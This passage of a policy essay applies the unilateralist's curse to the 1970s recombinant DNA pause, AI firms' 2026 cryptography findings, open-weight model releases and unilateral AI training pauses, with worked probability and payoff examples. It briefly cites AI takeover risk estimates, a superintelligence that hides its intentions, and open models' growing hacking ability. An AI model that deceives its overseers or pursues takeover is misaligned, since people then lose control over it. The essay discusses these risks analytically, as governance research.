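Bostrom and colleagues describe these votes as taking place among the actors able to carry out the project. That group is often easy to identify, but it may be badly skewed toward supporters of the project. Suppose twenty laboratories consider a harmful project worth −1. On average, about three overrate it enough to think it is good, and suppose only those three build the equipment. They will vote unanimously to launch, although the other seventeen thought the project was a mistake. Including the seventeen would solve the problem, but they may be hard to find because a laboratory that rejected an idea years ago may have left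 no record of considering it.

There is also a moral argument for a wider vote. If two of the three capable actors favor a project, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect think it is harmful, letting the three decide seems wrong. Those millions know more than the three about what they stand to lose, though they may know less about the technical facts.

Sometimes there is a case for limiting who votes. Suppose five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project, and four agree to abide by a vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues note that including it seems unfair, because it would influence the others without giving anything up. Excluding it might also encourage nations to commit to abiding by the vote. But the fifth nation could still launch the project, and if it has already decided to, the other four can't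 prevent the project by voting against it. Bostrom and colleagues don't settle who should get a vote.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about an experiment that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning. Berg's group wanted to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack worried that the result might cause cancer in people, as Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*

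Berg gave up the experiment, but other scientists still pursued it. According to Time's *Doomsday*, an account of the controversy, scientists planning the same type of experiment were requesting the materials for it two years later, and Berg recalled being "really shocked."

In July 1974, Berg and ten other American scientists published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as the small rings that bacteria carry, so the combined DNA might spread. The group asked only that researchers carefully weigh plans for a third kind, which inserted DNA from animal cells. They admitted that their concern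 rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay, or perhaps end, some worthwhile experiments, so they knowingly accepted the risk of wrongly blocking good research.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that many scientists objected to the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but everyone complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met lawyers, officials and reporters at the Asilomar conference center in California. They concluded, over the objections of some well-known participants, that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

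The guidelines at first banned some lines of research and required strict containment for others. Berg and Singer report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that officials relaxed the guidelines as evidence about the modified organisms accumulated. Twenty years after the meeting, most such experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them.

Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years without any documented harm to public health, and concludes that the scientists who had seen no risk were right. In hindsight, then, the moratorium wrongly blocked research. It did little damage, because it covered only a few kinds of experiment and the letter that began it also called for the meeting that would review it.

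Pausing the research may still have been the right decision in 1974. Suppose a short pause causes a loss of 5 units if the research is safe but prevents a loss of 100 if it isn't. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 5%, so most sensible pauses of this kind could turn out to be unnecessary.

The decision could have been shared more widely. Critics complained that scientists were taking the lead on a matter of public concern, and that the meeting ignored biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg and Singer reply that the organizers left out the ethical and legal questions deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because such applications were still remote. Berg also thinks the public trusted the process because the people who raised the alarm had the most to gain from continuing the research. Although he led the moratorium and is not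 a neutral judge of it, he doubts that it would work as well for later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells and genetically modified crops. Many of these involve commercial interests or conflicts over values, which leaves less room for consensus.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Two AI companies faced a similar decision in 2026, but about something they had already discovered. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose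 and when, and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods.

Either company could have published its findings without the other's consent. Both consulted the government and so deferred to an existing institution on disclosure, though they don't seem to have deferred on research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to suspend their work on cryptography, but they appeared to be continuing it, according to the Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

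Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, defends this distinction. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. (She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

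This is a strong argument against a pause by two companies, because everyone else could keep looking and defenders might lose their warning. But it also limits what secrecy can achieve. If other laboratories can find the same weaknesses, withholding the methods only delays an attack, and those laboratories already know from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies seem to be planning for this. They had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Whether the secrecy succeeds depends largely on how many other organizations finish the move before someone else finds and uses the weaknesses.

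Anthropic handled a separate set of results more openly. These concerned lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, and posed no practical threat to current systems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the company showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing on November 30. Elliot Glazer complained that weeks of secrecy had caused needless panic, but Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, thought people should have waited patiently for the disclosure.

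Glazer was right that these results were harmless, but outsiders could not know that while they were secret. The companies also had more serious findings at the time, so the rumors weren't baseless. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice results asked AI laboratories to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each, as well as which systems they had broken. Sharing all of this would pool the evidence, since a list of successful attacks is little evidence of how safe the other systems are.

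### The people who would have lost the vote

Deference also has a downside. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with clearance to read them presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

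Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear that following their own principle throughout history would have made the world better, because much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks their contemporaries opposed. In their 2013 working paper, they acknowledged that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church.

Critics of deference can also cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. They can argue that dissenters already risk their jobs, their funding and sometimes their freedom, so another rule favoring conformity would slow progress almost everywhere. On this view, everyone understands the dangers in the few areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology, and well-meaning people who act alone are a minor part of the problem.

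That last claim is doubtful. Joseph Rotblat and the staff of *The Progressive* were well-meaning, and both passed on knowledge about nuclear weapons. Some of the heroes also fall outside the theory, which concerns actors who share a goal. Slaveholders didn't share Tubman's goal, and some of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers exposed. Semmelweis is a harder case, because his colleagues presumably wanted their patients to live too. But a hospital could try hand washing in one ward and stop if it didn't help, so trying it didn't commit everyone else.

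Bostrom and colleagues suggest that acting alone may look better in hindsight than it was, because the successes were rarer than the failures but more dramatic. That bias doesn't tell us whether acting alone did more good than harm overall. Suppose one launch in ten gains 100 and the other nine lose 5 each. People who remember only the success will think too highly of acting alone, but the ten launches together still gain 55. If the nine lose 15 each, the ten together lose 35.

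Their better reply is that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting other pressures. If scholars were far too deferential to authority, a tendency to act alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. This concedes a good deal to the critics, because the right amount of extra deference then depends on how much there is already. Suppose fear of punishment already keeps each of the five actors in the table from launching below the best threshold of 1.14, and each then adds the same correction again. The threshold rises to 2.28, so bad projects go ahead only 0.3% of the time, but 59% of good ones never launch.

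Bostrom and colleagues think that the pressure to conform has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, now that scientists win prizes for being original and first. If so, the curse is more dangerous in science than it used to be. But a young researcher who depends on senior colleagues for funding may still face strong pressure to conform, and the balance between conformity and originality probably differs between fields.

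A wider electorate that included outsiders might also have supported Ellsberg's leak. But the outsiders couldn't have read the papers before voting, so they could have voted only on whether the public should see documents of that kind.

Actors can also defer without giving up their opinions, which Bostrom and colleagues put as "comply in action, defy in thought." A vote is useful only if people think for themselves. If 90 of 100 voters take their opinion from the same expert, a result of 90 to 10 reflects at most eleven separate judgments, and the ten dissenting votes may be better evidence than the other ninety. A group that punishes members for arguing that it is wrong will therefore make worse decisions. Under this rule, Galileo could have kept believing that the Earth moves, and perhaps kept arguing for it. The rule would not have helped Ellsberg, because telling people was the act in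 dispute.

### Where institutions already help

Armstrong asks for extra caution in three cases (extreme risks, weak regulation and new technologies), which can serve as a test of when to take the curse seriously. The test starts from an idea associated with the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, that a society's institutions contain lessons from its past problems. For example, when countries negotiate over pollution, they share information and argue about costs until all the powerful ones accept a deal, at least grudgingly. They negotiate to solve a coordination problem, but doing so also prevents the most optimistic country from deciding for everyone. Courts and markets can even make use of people's biases. A lawyer who overrates a client's case does less harm when the opposing lawyer does the same.

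As an example of an extreme risk that such protections may miss, Armstrong cites research that alters flu viruses in ways that could make an escape disastrous. When critics challenged this work, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Those safeguards were developed for ordinary experiments, and there is little reason to think they can handle a small chance of an enormous disaster.

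Recombinant DNA research met all three of Armstrong's conditions in 1974, so his test would have supported extra caution even though the experiments turned out to be safe. The test gives less reason to object to Ellsberg, because leaking documents to newspapers was not a new technology and the government had laws against it.

The cryptography findings are less clear-cut. Cryptographers have long reported flaws privately and replaced weak systems, so the companies had new standards ready to adopt. But those practices developed when humans were finding the flaws. If AI models start to find them faster than organizations can replace their systems, private reporting will give defenders too little time.

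## Releasing the weights of powerful models

A developer can publish a model's weights without anyone else's consent and can't take them back. This makes open-weight releases the clearest case in AI where one actor can launch a project alone. The danger depends on the model, because the freedom that lets one optimistic developer publish a harmful model also makes a useful one very hard to suppress.

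### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. It feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive social media posts, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI published two larger versions over the next six months while outside partners studied the risks. As of August, it planned to release the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, within a few months unless a partner's findings or signs of misuse gave it reason not to.

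Other people could also build a model the size of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, working independently, trained one in about a week, but decided not to publish it after discussing the decision with others. Tests had shown that his model was much weaker than GPT-2, but he wrote in *Addendum* that someone could use it as a shortcut to a stronger one, so releasing it would still have a "non-zero effect."

His restraint made little difference. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Two of the three known actors who could have released a model of this size were holding back, but the third released one anyway.

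When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Because this finding came with the release, it mostly concerned the smaller versions. But readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible, scoring it 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, although nobody had found them doing it.

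The Brown group's release therefore probably did little harm. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later compared forecasting AI risks to trading shares, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024), commenting on Clark's essay, adds that by then anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20. If the model had been dangerous, OpenAI's and Leahy's caution would have delayed the danger by only a few months.

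### Who can release what in 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, where the main developers are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, names only a few exceptions, such as models from Thinking Machines and NVIDIA.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, tested two open-weight models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of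 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months on hacking in October 2026, and at four months in general ability in May.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is even closer in general ability. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks these gaps, found that it matched a closed model released 64 days before its own weights came out in November, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

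Eleven companies, and probably more, could each decide alone to release their models' weights. The four Chinese companies, Thinking Machines, NVIDIA and Amazon already publish weights, though the last three are generally further behind. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta keep their best models closed but could publish them at any time.

But the right number depends on how capable the model is. Suppose only three companies can build a certain model today, and releasing it would be worth −1. If their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples, there is a 40% chance that at least one will release it. Once all eleven can build an equivalent, the chance rises to 85% without any of them becoming more reckless.

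### The case for publishing

Kimi K3 started a public dispute over open models in July 2026. It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies replied on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). NVIDIA's first version of the letter had 25 signatories, and by the end of the week there were 235, including OpenAI and Google.

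The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their best safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, needed such a model during a cyberattack in 2026. @IT reports that the company tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used one of Z.ai's open models instead. A defender with only closed models depends on the provider's software to tell defense from attack.

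Publishing weights also lets outsiders do research that they can't do through a company's service. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own work on model transparency, requires access to the weights. A closed developer can give selected researchers access, but the company then decides who can check its work.

The letter also warns that relying on a few closed models concentrates power and creates single points of failure. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) likewise warns of a "digital feudalism" in which everyone must rent essential technology from a handful of companies. By then, developers had shared 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. The essay argues that powerful open models should be legal unless there is strong evidence of a risk that can't be reduced by a measure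 with fewer downsides. It adds that AI developers aren't the only safeguard, since banks can block suspicious payments and suppliers can control dangerous materials.

The essay also states that even the best models of the time gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is out of date for hacking. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in AI hacking ability in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

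### The case for holding back

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter three days later in a statement saying that Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models and considers those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He is concerned about the most capable models, because developers can't withdraw published weights, monitor their use or reliably apply safeguards to them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

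He also disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence about cybersecurity, where a defender can run the same model as the attacker and fix flaws within days, but it is little evidence about biology. Even in cybersecurity, some defenders are slow. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

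The two sides partly agree about testing. AI Frontiers would accept mandatory outside testing before release if necessary, and Amodei says tests should decide whether open models are too risky. They disagree mainly about what to do when tests are inconclusive. Publishing by default makes sense if later evidence can still correct a mistake, but released weights can't be recalled, so later evidence can only stop the next release.

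A developer can also choose a level of access between publishing a model and keeping it private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several such levels. Most models could remain open. If a model passes a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they now apply for access to sensitive medical data. Others could experiment with it in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. This would preserve much of the research value, but not the independence from providers that supporters of open weights also want.

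Such a policy does little if only some developers adopt it. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open model R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, and DeepSeek had published it with few restrictions. The benchmarks didn't measure those dangers, so R1 may have been safer than its scores suggest, but nothing required DeepSeek to check.

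### Time to prepare

Scott Alexander gives a reason not to fight open models yet in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He estimates that they trail closed models by about six months and expects this to continue. People would therefore see a dangerous new ability first in closed models and have about six months to prepare.

Alexander also expects disasters to arrive gradually. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and governments to react to the first small attack. In his view, campaigning for restrictions before then would use up political influence that safety advocates need for threats that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions. He acknowledges that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one is possible.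 He thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get governments' attention.

The first part of the argument fits the theory well. A developer that publishes six months after a closed equivalent has better evidence than one that publishes first. If the standard deviation of the eleven companies' errors fell from 1 to 0.5, the chance that one of them would release a model worth −1 would drop from 85% to 22%. But closed models run with safeguards, so six months without harm may show only that the safeguards worked.

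The time also helps only if defenders can finish preparing. Six months may be enough to fix the worst flaws in important software, but by Amodei's estimate it is far too short to prepare for biological attacks. And if governments ban new releases after a first small attack, the model the attackers used will still be available. Waiting is therefore reasonable when each new model adds only a little danger, but much riskier when a single model could add a lot.

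Moonshot has adopted a version of this idea. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability." It removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%, still above its predecessor's score. A model weaker than the best closed models can still give attackers something new if it is the first of its strength that they can use without safeguards.

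### What one more release adds

Developers often argue that withholding a model is pointless because someone else will publish a similar one. This can be true. By November 2019, language models larger than GPT-2 were already public, so OpenAI's final release added little benefit or harm.

The argument that someone else will release an equivalent model is weaker when the other release is only likely. Suppose publishing a model would do 100 units of net harm, and there is a 90% chance that a rival will publish an equivalent at the same time. Publishing would still add 10 units of expected harm. If several developers rely on this argument, they may cause the release they predict, since each is the rival the others expect to publish.

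If the rival is certain to publish later, the developer's decision affects only the months in between. Suppose that a model gives its users 8 units of benefit a month. Misuse does 20 units of harm a month for the first six months after closed models reach the same ability, while defenders prepare, and 5 a month after that. Publishing at the start of those six months instead of at the end does 72 units of net harm. But if a rival would otherwise publish at ten months, publishing at six adds 12 units of net benefit. A release that would be harmful in January can therefore be beneficial by July. If defenders can't prepare, misuse keeps doing 20 units of harm a month, and waiting doesn't make the release beneficial.

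An "equivalent" model must also be equivalent for the people who might misuse it. Few people can run the largest open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialized chips. Many more people could use an equally capable model that ran on a single chip, even though the two models would have the same test scores. Price matters for the same reason. In AISI's tests, one long hacking attempt cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's less capable V4-Pro.

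### Estimates or interests

These calculations assume that releasers mean well but sometimes misjudge a model, yet many have commercial reasons to publish. RedMonk notes that open models help NVIDIA sell hardware, IBM sell consulting and Alibaba attract cloud customers. Moonshot can keep selling access to a model after publishing it, as a Brookings Institution researcher explains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot's license also requires large companies that sell K3.1 Pro as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest, and some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

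The unilateralist's curse comes only from mistaken estimates. If even one of the eleven companies would publish a model it knew to be harmful, the 85% figure is too low, because that company would publish every time.

Moonshot's decision to weaken K3.1 Pro shows how hard it can be to identify a company's motives. The company gave up some performance, which suggests that it cares about the danger or about its reputation. But it announced the change about a week after China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, so it may have been responding to the government.

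OpenAI and Google signed the letter in favor of open weights but keep their strongest models closed. They probably have commercial reasons for this, so their decision is only weak evidence that releasing the weights would be dangerous.

### Applying the questions

The answers to the six questions from the section on approvals depend on the model. The first case is a model well below any dangerous ability, with a true value of +1. If any of eleven companies can publish an equivalent, the public will almost certainly get one. Even if every company underrated it by 1.2, there would be a 99.8% chance of at least one publishing. In this case, having many companies able to release the model is useful, and a veto by a few cautious ones would do more harm than good.

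For a model that may be dangerous, the third question, about the possible gains and losses, matters most. Suppose a release would probably produce a gain of 1 but has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Then R, the expected loss from bad releases divided by the expected gain from good ones, is about 10, so a panel of five independent reviewers should require four approvals. If tests reduce the chance of disaster to 1 in 100,000, R falls to 0.01 and two approvals are enough, so a good test can justify publishing a model as well as withholding it.

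Few outsiders can block a release. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent leading models. This was useful evidence for Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, but the testers had no veto over the company.

Before publishing the weights, a developer can offer the model through its own servers for a while. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, but for only 12 days. OpenAI took nine months to release the weights of a much weaker model. A longer trial would give testers time to find problems while the developer could still fix them, and users would lose little if the model turned out to be safe.

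The developers also make some of the same errors, since they can all read the same government assessment. Their bias is harder to judge because they have commercial reasons both to release weights and to withhold them. The false alarm over GPT-2 may also make them too quick to dismiss later warnings about much more capable models.

The more companies that can release a model, the less any one company's caution can achieve. Suppose all eleven companies use panels of five reviewers and require four approvals. If the reviewers err independently, there is a 3% chance that at least one company will publish a model worth −1, while a model worth +1 will still almost certainly be published. If one of the eleven instead relies on a single reviewer, the chance of a harmful release rises to 18%. Even stricter panels at the other ten would barely lower that chance.

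## Training stronger models, and pausing alone

A company can stop a training run after starting it, though it can't take back published weights. The larger worry is that several developers are trying to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and if one succeeds, everyone else will have to live with the result. That makes training a launch situation. Whether it is also a case of the unilateralist's curse depends on why the developers keep going.

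### A curse, a race or both

Sharing evidence helps against the curse, but dealing with a race requires an agreement that the parties can enforce. Developers' statements in 2026 suggest that they face both problems.

In January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would pause too. He said "I think so," but added that coordination would be hard, according to the transcript in Liron Shapira's *Special Report*. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow," according to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Both statements describe a race, in which participants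 would slow down if everyone else did, but not alone.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives reasons of both kinds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He could hold that view while agreeing with his rivals about every technical risk. But he also thinks that developers can build AI safely and that the right choices can make the risks "very small," though these estimates could be wrong. He thinks Anthropic should stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

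Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself, is much more worried. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast as they can. Amodei's "very small" estimate assumes much more care, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other. But Christiano thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies, so he and Amodei do disagree, despite having seen much of the same evidence.

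*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to judge a development's risk from "capability restraint," the ability to hold back when safety requires it. The unilateralist's curse is mainly a failure of judgment, while the race between developers is mainly a failure of restraint. An industry can have both problems, and fixing one may help little if the other remains.

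### When a pause needs only trust

A simple game shows how the two problems interact. Suppose two equally matched developers can each pause or continue. Each developer gets 100 if it builds a safe superintelligence first, 40 if its rival does, and zero if there is a catastrophe. If both pause until safety research improves, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. If either continues, the chance is higher. The table shows a developer's expected payoff when that chance is 20% and when it is 50%.

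| What the two developers do | Payoff if the risk is 20% | Payoff if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Both continue | 56 | 35 |
| It continues, the rival pauses | 80 | 50 |
| It pauses, the rival continues | 32 | 20 |

When the risk is 20%, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although each would prefer that both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the two shared all their evidence and agreed on every number, they could still race.

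When the risk is 50%, a developer gets 50 by breaking a pause and 66.5 by keeping it, so neither wants to continue if it is confident the other has stopped. But a developer that expects its rival to continue will continue too, because it gets 35 by continuing and only 20 by pausing alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The developers need a way to reassure each other, but penalties aren't necessary.

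With these payoffs, one game becomes the other when the risk reaches 33.5%. Better evidence can therefore help even in a race, if it convinces the developers that winning isn't worth the risk. But mistaken estimates can also start a race that nobody would otherwise want. If the true risk is 50% but one developer believes it is 20%, that developer will break the pause, and the other will then see no point in keeping it.

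How much the developers dislike each other's success also matters. Trust would be enough at any risk above 14.5% if a rival's safe superintelligence were worth 80 instead of 40, but only above 52.5% if it were worth nothing. Two American companies might see each other's victory as a disappointment, while a government might see an enemy's as a disaster, so the same estimate of the technical danger could support a voluntary pause between companies but not between countries.

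The game assumes that a developer continuing alone takes as much risk as two racing each other. With nobody close behind, the developer might slow down and be more careful. That would lower its risk but also make breaking the pause more tempting.

### A pause that anyone can break

A joint pause is also a project, and any developer able to continue training stronger models can veto it by doing so. The same company can therefore launch a training project alone and block a pause alone.

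Suppose a pause is worth +1, and five developers judge it as the five reviewers did in the earlier examples. The chance that at least one refuses to pause is 57.8%. This is also the chance that at least one starts a harmful training run worth −1, because the two are the same event. One developer overrates the training, so the run goes ahead and the pause fails. Adding the two risks together would count that event twice.

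If training is beneficial, a pause is the harmful project, and it happens only if all five developers underrate the training. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. Companies are therefore very unlikely to agree to a needless pause unless something misleads them all, such as a frightening but mistaken test result. This protection doesn't apply to a pause imposed by a government, which doesn't need the developers' agreement.

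When a developer reasons from the decisive case, in which the others hold back, their restraint is evidence that training is dangerous, but it also makes breaking the pause more rewarding. The developer can therefore learn from the others' caution and still decide to take advantage of it. In the table, at a risk of 20%, continuing earns 56 if the rival also continues and 80 if the rival pauses.

A credible threat to resume would reduce the temptation to break a pause. If the other developer restarts as soon as it sees a violation, the violator mostly gets the payoff from both continuing, 56, which is less than the 66.5 from both pausing. With these numbers, the violator would need about a 44% chance of finishing before anyone notices to gain from breaking the pause.

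Much then depends on how quickly others can spot a violation. When the companies are in one country, employees, suppliers and auditors might reveal it. Violations are much harder to detect between countries. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the advisory company Gladstone AI, expects that after a deadly AI accident the American president would ask China's leader for a halt. But he argues that the technology to confirm that China had stopped doesn't yet exist.

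One proposal would reduce the number of actors able to break a pause. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that chip makers stop producing chips that can train new models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe a pause of perhaps ten years. They think it could work because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Governments would also have to deal with the training chips already in data centers.

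American antitrust law may also discourage companies from pausing together. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the question of whether the law might treat an agreement to slow down as collusion to restrict production. Even if it did, each company would still be free to stop alone.

### The argument over stopping alone

In his autumn 2026 essay "Against SURA," Scott Alexander criticized the idea that a company should stop even if its rivals won't. He called this idea SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness." By his definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, companies that take seriously the problem of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) must stop, whatever they expect rivals to do. Their employees, including those working on safety, should quit, and countries that understand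 the danger should restrict AI even if others race ahead.

Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen and wants a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin summarizes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Companies that care about alignment first get as far ahead of the others as they can. Just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, they pause among themselves and use their lead to make one system as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. Alexander objects that SURA would take the careful companies out of the race and so ruin Plan C.

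**Would anyone follow?** The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander is attacking the weakest version of a pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company announce it has stopped training more capable models and, perhaps, running smaller experiments with the same aim. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and would move staff to alignment and product work rather than fire them. It would resume if the others didn't pause.

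A company considering a pause on its own can accept a lower chance that others will follow if it is able to resume later. Suppose a joint pause is worth 20 units. If the company stops for good and nobody follows, the world loses 10 units because a careful developer no longer has any influence. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance that others follow is above 33%. If the company can resume after a few months, with a loss of only 1 unit, the chance needs to be above only about 5%.

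Irving also disagrees with Alexander about whether it is easier to persuade companies to promise a conditional pause than to pause. Irving argues that a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals will do, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. This is a good point, but it is also a problem for Irving's own plan. Someone has to decide whether the other companies have followed, and a company that is no longer gaining ground on its rivals will be tempted to conclude early that they haven't.

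Mowshowitz makes a different objection, that Alexander judges SURA by what would happen if every careful company adopted it. He agrees that this would badly damage Plan C. But one company slowing down, or a few employees resigning in public, might raise enough awareness to help both plans.

Plan C needs a lead long enough to finish the safety work. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Alexander thinks a very good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of success, compared with his overall estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe. In an exchange with Alexander that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka calls it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Habryka is right, a company that stops gives up very little, because its lead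 would have been too short anyway.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also thinks safety will take many years of slower development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends a national version of the conditional pause. The United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.
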